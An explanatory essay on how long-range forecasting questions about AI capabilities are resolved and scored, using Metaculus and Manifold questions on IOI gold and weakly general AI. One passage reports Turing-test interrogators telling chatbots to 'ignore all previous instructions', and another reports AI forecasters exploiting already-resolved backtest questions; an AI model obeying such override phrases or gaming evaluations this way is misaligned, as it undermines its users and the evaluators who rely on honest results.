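# Resolving long-range forecasting questions about AI capabilities

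## What does it mean to resolve a forecasting question?

A forecasting question is a question about the future, published with written conditions, called resolution criteria, for deciding its answer. People answer with probabilities. Later, someone uses the criteria to decide what happened. This decision is the question's resolution, and a formula uses it to score each person's probabilities. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the criteria differently, they are predicting different things, and one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

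Unlike an election result or an inflation figure, an AI system's first success at a difficult task doesn't come on a date known in advance. It may be decades away, and it may happen without anyone outside one company noticing.

### One question, from opening to score

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Contestants get three problems and five hours on each of two days, and roughly one in twelve wins a gold medal. On 13 September 2022, the Metaculus user qumeric asked for the date on which an AI system would first perform at gold-medal level (*When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, 2022).

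A trader copied the criteria into a comment on *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a version of the same question on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money. The AI system had to reach a gold-medal score on the latest IOI test. It could use any amount of computing power, but it had the same five hours as the students for each set of three problems, at most 50 submissions per problem and no internet connection. It also could not have seen the problems beforehand, for instance in its training data. If no system managed this before 1 January 2080, the answer would be "> December 31, 2079".

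Forty-one people forecast on this question. On a date question, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads their probability over possible dates, and Metaculus combines the curves into a community forecast that gives recent ones more weight. Forecasters could revise their curves until the close date, 31 December 2079, after which Metaculus accepts no new forecasts.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), OpenAI reported that an early version of its o3 model had reached gold level on the 2024 problems, scoring 395.64 points against a gold threshold of about 360. Metaculus' administrators, who alone can resolve questions on the site, recorded the answer as 3 February 2025, 12:00 UTC. Metaculus uses noon when the criteria give a day without a time. The midpoint of the last community forecast was 28 November 2025, about ten months after the recorded date. Once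 the answer was recorded, Metaculus could score the forecasters, weighting each forecast by how long it had stood.

### "By what year?" and "when?"

The Metaculus question is a date question, meaning that its answer is a day. Manifold's version was a yes/no question about whether an AI would win IOI gold before 2025. It resolved NO on 1 January 2025. A second Manifold question, identical except for a deadline one year later, resolved YES on 18 April 2025.

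A distribution over dates answers every yes/no question of this kind, because the total probability before the deadline is the probability of a yes. At one point while the IOI question was open, the Metaculus community forecast put 25% of the probability before 17 March 2025, 50% before 7 January 2026, 75% before 16 June 2027 and 0.2% after 2079. The community's answer to "before 2026?" was therefore just under 50%, because the 50% date fell one week into that year. Its answer to "before 2027?" was between 50% and 75%, or about 67% if the probability was spread evenly between those two dates. Its answer to "before 2080?" was 99.8%.

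A yes/no forecast can't be converted into a forecast of the date. A forecaster who gives 50% to "before 2026?" may think that if the medal doesn't come in 2025, it will almost certainly come in 2026, or that it will take another thirty years. The yes/no forecast gives only one point on the curve, and recovering the rest takes several questions with different deadlines.

### Questions that end without an answer

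A yes/no question normally resolves to Yes or No, and a date question to a date. But a date question's scale has a last date, and the event may not have happened by then. Metaculus resolved "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" as "> March 29, 2022" because no booster had flown by that date, the upper end of the range. Forecasters could not learn from this resolution how much later the flight would come.

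Metaculus has two further outcomes, and it scores nobody under either. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for example because reports conflict or the expected data source has stopped reporting. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, usually because its author did not foresee what happened or relied on a false assumption. Metaculus only made annulment a separate category in April 2023, so older cases of both kinds appear as Ambiguous. One of them was about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, but the author did not know that Facebook had already added one before the question opened.

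A question can be annulled soon after it opens, even if many people have forecast on it. In January 2025, about 1,300 people forecast on Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), which concerned orders placed through one of several AI interfaces. Metaculus annulled the question twenty days after opening it, when the community forecast was 75%. RyanBeck (2023) asked when an AI model or feature would be released. That question could have stayed open until June 2026 but was annulled after eight days.

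Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company FutureSearch. The paper estimates a rate of about 4% for questions written by FutureSearch's own AI system, based on a sample of 100 that an expert resolved by hand. Three of the 100 needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the permitted sources never published the figure. All of these questions were due to resolve within about three months of being written, so the 4% is a poor guide to questions that run for decades.

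### How a forecast becomes a score

The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the simplest of the common scores. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the subject 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, respectively.

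The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and there is no lower limit. The same two forecasts score ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45.

The two groups have almost the same Brier score but clearly different logarithmic scores. The gap between logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was nearly four times as high. Metaculus says it prefers logarithmic scores because of this sensitivity to differences below 10% and above 90%. The drawback is that they heavily penalize misplaced certainty. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus keeps yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

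Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating the probability they really believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and can expect 0.72 points, but one who says 5% can expect 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54, so the honest forecast scores higher.

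For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. Cosma Shalizi's *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines the loss as the squared error, and its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score gets worse if the forecaster reports anything other than their honest probability.

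Metaculus scores a date forecast by taking the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the recorded date, rather than of a probability, because the probability of any exact instant is zero. Suppose the recorded date is 3 February 2025, and one person spread their probability evenly over 2025 and 2026 while another spread theirs evenly over the ten years from 2025 to 2034. The first person's curve is five times as high at that date, so they score better by ln 5, or about 1.6. A curve that began in 2026 would have zero height there and get an infinitely bad score, so Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve to keep the score finite, though still very bad. If the event falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster placed beyond that edge, as it would for a yes/no question.

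### Four dates

All of this assumes there is one date to record. That is nearly true of elections. A candidate wins on polling day, broadcasters report it that night, officials certify the count soon afterwards, and a forecasting site can resolve the question at about the same time. Some election questions resolve on the first call and allow the answer to be corrected if the final count differs.

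Some AI questions are that simple. The event in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) was a public announcement, so it could not happen in secret, and Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 8 August 2025. But a system can have a capability for some time before anyone outside the laboratory hears of it. Four dates then differ, as they did for the IOI medal.

| Date | Definition | IOI gold |
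|---|---|---|
| Attainment date | The day on which an AI system first could do what the criteria require | Unknown, since OpenAI gave no date for its test of o3 |
| Disclosure date | The day on which someone first described or showed the capability in public | February 2025 |
| Confirmation date | The day on which independent checking established that the system had met the criteria | Doubtful; summer 2025 at a stretch |
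| Ruling date | The day on which the person or body in charge declared the question resolved | Apparently by 18 April 2025 |

The confirmation date is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI tested o3 on the 2024 problems after the contest was over and published the result itself. The 2025 test was stricter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, an OpenAI system entered the online track of the 2025 IOI under the students' time and submission limits, and only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it. But that system was a group of models working together on new problems, so its result makes the earlier claim about o3 more believable without confirming it. Metaculus had also already resolved the question by then.

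Some question writers allow for the delay between a result and its publication. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required a gold-level result on the 2025 problems and allowed one further month for reliable publications to report it. Outsiders may be unable to test a system even when its result is disclosed promptly. When OpenAI announced its gold-level result in July 2025, it said it would not release a model of that strength for several months, according to the text of the announcement on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The resolution criteria should specify which of the four dates counts as the answer, but they often don't.

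### What distance in time adds

The horizon of a question is the time between its opening and the last date on which its answer could fall. For the IOI question it was 57 years. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a horizon of 180 years, and the community still puts 2.2% of its probability after that. Wording that is clear to its author can become unclear long before the horizon ends. Metaculus' *Question Checklist* tells writers to use absolute dates, because ten years on a reader may not know when "in the next 100 years" began. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an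 arbiter had to settle it.

Someone also has to keep watching for events that might resolve a question. Once someone notices such an event, the ruling need not take long. Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, and Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15. But people can be slow to notice, even when they have bet on the answer. OpenAI's IOI result was public in February 2025, and the first trader to mention it under Manifold's "before 2026" question did so the following month, two and a half years after qumeric first asked, adding that apparently nobody there had noticed. A question from 2022 that comes due in 2060 may have no bettors left to follow it.

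Late rulings lead to backdating, where the date recorded as the answer is earlier than the date of the ruling. Metaculus routinely does this on date questions, where forecasters predict the day the criteria were met, even if the decision comes later. The recorded date can therefore fall in a period for which another question has already resolved. One trader on Manifold's "before 2025" question had bought YES around the time of o3's announcement in December 2024, hoping that some members of the public would get access in time to run the test. None did, and the question resolved NO on New Year's Day. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the test itself on an early version of o3, but did not say when. If it ran the test in December, and Metaculus had recorded that date, the right answer on Manifold would have been YES.

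## How long must a question stay open?

Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The average wait is 20 years, but a question that stays open for 20 years has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of closing before the milestone arrives. The question must stay open for 45 years to have a 90% chance that the milestone arrives before it closes, and for 77 years to have a 98% chance. A question that asks for a date therefore needs a range several times as long as the typical wait if it is likely to resolve to a date rather than "later than this".

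Like Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, which has a 180-year horizon, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has a very long range. It asks about a more capable system and, as of October 2025, was due to close on 24 December 2199. Metaculus forecasters put little probability beyond that date, 2.7% in December 2024 and 1.7% two months later.

### What a 2035 cut-off would have hidden

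At the end of October 2025, the median Metaculus community forecast for Barnett's question was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability after June 2045. A year later, the median was 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability from October 2036 onward. If the question had covered dates only through 2035, the 2025 forecast would have had about 45% of its probability after that range, and the 2026 forecast about 28%, assuming probability was spread evenly between quartiles. That share would have appeared as a single number, so readers could not have distinguished a community that expected general AI in 2037 from one that expected it in 2090.

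Some ranges would hide even that number. Metaculus' older questions have closed bounds, as Metaculus explained in a 2023 analysis of its AI forecasts, meaning that forecasters cannot put any probability outside the range. On newer questions either end can be open. With a closed bound at the end of 2035, forecasters would have had to fit their whole curve into the years before it. If they had kept the curve's shape and scaled it up, the midpoint would have been about April 2029 in the first forecast and May 2029 in the second. The real midpoint moved more than two and a half years earlier between those forecasts, and the closed question would have shown almost no change. (By early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus was 15 April 2030.)

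### Why the first arrivals mislead

Suppose 100 independent milestones each have a 5% chance of arriving in any given year until they arrive. After six years, about 26 will have arrived, since 1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.265. If an arrival in the first year counts as a wait of one year, an arrival in the second as two, and so on, the average wait among those 26 is 3.35 years, while the true average for all milestones is 20 years. The 26 waits are each correct, but their average is too low because they exclude every wait longer than six years.

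For the other 74, an observer knows only that the wait is longer than six years. These cases are censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event could happen. Leaving them out is called right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of measuring the time from first symptoms to death using only patients who have already died. The estimate is too short because it omits patients who will die later. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* reports that the error is worst while an epidemic is growing quickly, since many patients have only just fallen ill and only the shortest stays have ended. A forecasting site that opens more AI questions every year has the same problem.

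Suppose a forecaster knows about the 5% and draws a perfect probability curve for each of the 100 milestones. The cumulative probability reaches 25% during the sixth year and 50% during the fourteenth. After six years, all 26 resolved questions will have resolved before the 50% point, and about 23 of them before the 25% point. Anyone who looked only at resolved questions would conclude that progress had been much faster than forecast, even though the forecast was exactly right.

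To correct this, count the open questions as well. Divide the number of arrivals by the total number of years that all the milestones have spent waiting. The 26 arrivals waited 26 × 3.35 = 87 years between them, and the 74 others have waited 74 × 6 = 444 years so far:

26 / (87 + 444) = 0.049

That is 4.9% a year, or an average wait of 20.4 years. (It would be exactly 5% without the rounding to whole milestones.) The estimate is rough because, with only 26 arrivals, it could by chance fall anywhere between about 3% and 7%, or an average wait of 15 to 33 years.

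The calculation also assumes that every milestone has the same chance of arriving every year. Suppose instead that 50 of the milestones have a 10% chance each year and the other 50 are impossible. After six years about 23 would have arrived, and the same division would give an annual chance of 4.4%. Six years of data can't reliably separate the two cases. After thirty years, about 79 milestones would have arrived in the first case and 48 in the second. Counting open questions removes the bias toward early arrivals, but learning what happens to the slow milestones still requires a long period of observation.

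### The same bias in yes/no questions

A yes/no question with a distant deadline can resolve Yes at any time, but it normally can't resolve No until the deadline. If the question for each of the 100 milestones is "will it arrive within 20 years?", the right forecast is 64%. After six years, 26 of the questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No, so a forecaster who said 64% seems far too cautious.

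In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts still looked too low at every check made before the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024, with about 435,000 forecasts. Only 35 of them (1.7%) had deadlines after that month. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done long before. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. It could only raise the frequency, because a question can resolve this early only if the event has happened. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

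The simplest remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if others have already resolved. For the 100 milestones, this would leave nothing to score for 20 years. Lehmann prefers to ask for a distribution over dates, which already includes the probability that a milestone will have arrived by today. The perfect forecaster's curve gives each milestone a 26% chance of arriving within six years, and 26 of the 100 arrived in that time.

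Tests of AI forecasters on past questions can have the same flaw. If a question about whether an event will happen before 2040 already has an answer in 2025, that answer must be yes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system could use this reasoning to answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could be checked on the day of the test.

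### What the resolved AI questions show

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. For each question, the analyst used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the outcome had become obvious. Only seven of Metaculus's 41 date questions about AI had resolved at the time. Six of those seven events came before the forecast's median date, and five came before its 25th percentile.

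The analyst recognized that the seven were likely to be early ones and went back to all 41 questions. For each, the community's curve implied a probability that the event would have happened by the time of the study.

| Implied probability of an arrival by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 2 |

The probabilities add up to between 6 and 16 expected arrivals, depending on where in each band the forecasts were, and there were seven. The resolved questions alone therefore suggest that AI progressed faster than the community expected, while all 41 questions together suggest that progress was, if anything, slower. The evidence is thin, and one of the open questions in the last row should perhaps have resolved already.

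The analyst also looked at 41 yes/no questions on whether some AI development would happen by a deadline. The community expected about 17 of them to resolve Yes, and 11 did. All of these questions had run for less than a year, half of them for 77 days or less, so there was little time for early developments to resolve some questions Yes while the rest stayed open. If the questions were independent, the community's forecasts would imply only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer resolving Yes. But a single breakthrough, or a slow year, can decide many AI questions at once, so the result is less surprising than that.

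Prieto studied a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. AI systems had done better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than forecasters expected, but computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly than expected. Many of these questions asked for a figure on a set date, which makes them less vulnerable to the bias because fast progress doesn't make them resolve sooner. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate on longer questions, but was comparing horizons of under a year with those of about two years.

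Metaculus' 2023 analysis was larger, with 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes/no questions, the community's average Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The other 88 asked for a number or a date. For these, Metaculus averaged the Brier scores over every possible yes/no question of the form "will the answer be below x?" The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat probability curve. These results show that the forecasts contained information, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of distant milestones, since a long question could be in the sample only if it had already resolved. Barnett's question, which Metaculus gave as an example of the most meaningful kind of AI question, was excluded because it was still open.

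### Learning from old forecasts

Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s have had plenty of time to come true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for collections of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead to measure their accuracy, but found it difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that reliable weather predictions would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define how accurate a prediction must be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Muehlhauser's researchers found gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

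Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's predictions came true, it matters whether they had been 50% or 90% confident. There was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster could look good by predicting only easy things. The organizers often had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. Even when one forecasting method did better than another, the studies could rarely show why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far any of their findings would apply to other kinds of forecast.

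A good experiment would avoid most of these problems, but it would take at least ten years to produce a result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already started one. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which reached their deadline in 2022. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders, including successful secessions. Some forecasters specialized in one of these subjects.

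The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. No forecaster could have known this share in advance, so the base rate is a demanding comparison.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
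|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts were still useful 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to cases where a country became a nuclear power and 9% to cases where it did not. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and by year 25 everyone's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the base rate.

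Brier scores tend to get worse over longer periods partly because more events happen. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues used a measure that avoids this: the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, but the score on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear programs have more regular causes, whereas borders change for varied local reasons.

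These results are encouraging for long questions in general, but they are weak evidence about AI. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on very few events. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI capabilities have changed faster, and it isn't clear whether their causes are more like those of nuclear programs or of border changes.

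### The case for shorter horizons

Tetlock's 1997 forecasters had to wait until 2022 for their last scores. A government deciding now how to regulate AI can't wait that long to find out whose forecasts to trust. If a question ends in 2030, people can still use the answer, and forecasters still have time to learn from their mistakes. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, which discusses the early results of a forecasting tournament, goes further and compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls, arguing that a distant outcome depends on too many intermediate events for anyone to account for them properly.

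Question writers can ask about several deadlines at once. In 2022, Metaculus and the data website Our World in Data chose 30 measures of human progress, including the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. Forecasters predicted the value of each in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. This let the organizers score some forecasts within a few years and still record what people expected in the long run. But they offered prizes for accuracy only on the 2023 and 2025 forecasts, and rewarded good comments for the later years instead.

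A forecast on a long-running date question can be scored before the question closes. The October 2026 forecast for Barnett's question gave a 25% probability that general AI would arrive before 26 March 2028. On that day, anyone can score the forecast as if it had answered a yes/no question with that deadline. The Brier score will be 0.25² ≈ 0.06 if general AI has not arrived and 0.75² ≈ 0.56 if it has. Anyone can do the same at the forecast's median date, in November 2030. A question that runs until 2199 can therefore give its first results in less than two years and still keep the forecasts for later dates.

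These early scores all concern one event. If general AI arrives in 2029, the questions "before 2030?", "before 2040?" and "before 2050?" all resolve yes on the same day, which is much less informative than resolving questions about three separate milestones. Scores on near deadlines are also an uncertain guide to scores on far ones, as the border forecasts showed.

Asking about several deadlines can reveal mistakes that a single short-range question would miss. If an event's yearly chance is constant and a forecaster gives it 10% over five years, the forecast should be 1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more did not raise their forecasts for longer periods enough to match this calculation. They may have stayed too close to their first answer or expected the risk to fall.

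## Why do resolution criteria go out of date?

On 18 January 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony asked when the first weakly general AI system would be devised, tested and publicly announced. About 1,800 people have since made forecasts. According to the background text in Metaculus (2023), surveys of experts had produced dates for general AI from 2040 to well past 2100, and the question was meant to narrow that range. The word "weakly" came later, and the page's address still contains an older title that called the system an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

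Nobody can settle a question about "general AI" without saying what that means, so the criteria list tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. A single "unified" system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test "reliably", in a version "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense;
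- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

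The question was still open in a 2026 Metaculus listing, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, leaving only the Atari game. All three results are open to dispute, and they come from three different systems, whereas the question requires a single system.

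### Did GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test?

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post by hold_my_fish on the discussion site LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the finals from archived pages. There were four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person, and a program won silver if it fooled half the judges. The contest last took place in 2019, in a different format without judges, and the organizers then discontinued it.

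The best evidence that an AI system has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each of the 1,023 games analyzed, an interrogator had up to five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side and then chose the one that seemed human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and mostly writes fewer than five words, and 36% of the time when it was given no character to play. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

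Turing suggested a five-minute test, and Jones and Bergen have a good case that theirs was the first experiment in which a machine passed the standard test. It is less clear that they ran a Loebner-type test, because Loebner judges had five times as long in each round. Most interrogators in the experiment also made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Because Loebner judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, Metaculus' administrators read the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

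Expert judges might have caught GPT-4.5. The interrogators who did best said something strange or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, a common way to trip up a language model. But participants who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them, so expertise may matter less than Metaculus assumes. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer tests and expert judges.

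The word "reliably" causes a separate problem. With only four judges, luck decides many contests. If each judge chooses independently, the success rates from the five-minute experiment give these chances of fooling at least two out of four:

| System | Chance of fooling one judge | Chance of winning silver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 playing a character | 73% | 94% |
| A perfect imitation of a person | 50% | 69% |
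| GPT-4.5 without a character | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |

A perfect imitation would lose almost a third of the time, and ELIZA would win almost a quarter of the time. One contest therefore can't show that a system passes reliably, and the criterion doesn't include a required number of contests.

The verdict can also depend on the standard of comparison. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each interrogator talk to only one partner, either a person or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and Jones and Bergen called this a pass. But interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 would have failed if the standard were matching people. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether language models have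 passed the Turing test.

### The other tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by understanding the situation. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Mollick seems to have credited GPT-3 too early, because OpenAI's 2020 results were just under 90% on the original schemas and well under 90% on Winogrande, a larger and harder set. Today's leading models would very probably exceed 90%, but both sets have been on the internet for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

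The SAT criterion is meant to prevent this by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile in 2023, according to Blockchain.News, far above the required 75th. But developers train their models on large parts of the web, where old SAT exams are easy to find, so GPT-4 may well have broken the limit. Outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish a list of what they used.

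No one seriously doubts that current systems can do the mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The SAT clause could still keep the question open. Naming exams from 2015 to 2020 protected the criterion against later changes to the SAT, such as the move from paper to digital, but those exams become more likely to appear in training data every year.

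Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, including this one. But Agent57 couldn't take an SAT, and it learned from billions of frames, far more than the roughly 22 million in 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second. A language model has a different advantage, since it may have been trained on guides to the game. The criteria mention only "visual inputs and standard controls", so it is unclear whether a system trained on a guide still counts as learning the game from the screen.

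The unified-system clause was meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays a game. AGI Society makes a similar distinction about claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Around the time of those claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof that a more capable internal model had produced and Astra had helped verify. The proof was evidence of what OpenAI could build, but not that Astra could have found it. Mollick's list has the same weakness. A developer could also satisfy the clause by training one model specifically on all four tests, without building anything very general.

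### How questions break

The Loebner Prize is an example of a source that disappeared. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. It was due to close in March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous after 33 days, when only five people had forecast. The weakly general AI question could still be resolved after the prize ended because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win silver, and such a test can take place without the prize.

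Other questions rely on the same idea. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters and closed with the community at 60%, then had to wait for a ruling. Because the Loebner contests had ended, these forecasters had to predict which test Metaculus would accept as well as how AI would improve. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), the community estimates that AGI will take another 1.3 years to develop. The unclear criterion for the silver test holds up this question too, because nobody can start counting until there is an agreed date for when the test was passed.

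A test can also stop being useful while it is still running. Systems may have seen the answers, as with the Winograd schemas, or they may all score close to 100%, which is called saturation. Saturation can now happen within months. ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out the rules without instructions, came out in March 2026, as Willison noted. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. But according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that score came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In the standard setup, where the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. A question about when an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have had two defensible answers unless it specified the setup.

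Some tests are still usable, but nobody has much reason to run them. A result on Montezuma's Revenge would have been impressive in 2020, but a developer in 2026 has newer tests to advertise, and the old game mostly interests forecasters. Even among them interest is limited. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a 30-minute limit, had 61 forecasters in 2025. The Turing test has a further difficulty, because companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and treat a lecture as a sign of a chatbot. Passing would require a version that behaves like an ordinary person, and a company with a capable model may never want to build one.

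The same thing can happen outside AI. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) was conditional on someone conducting such a test by April 2023. That condition wasn't met, so Metaculus annulled the question, as its rules require, and discarded the forecasts of 162 people.

### When the wording and the purpose disagree

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He didn't name a test that would establish this. The Metaculus question about weakly general AI sounds more modest, but it requires specific evidence. Someone who shares Brockman's view could therefore think that general AI has arrived while the question remains unresolved because of its requirement involving a 1980s video game.

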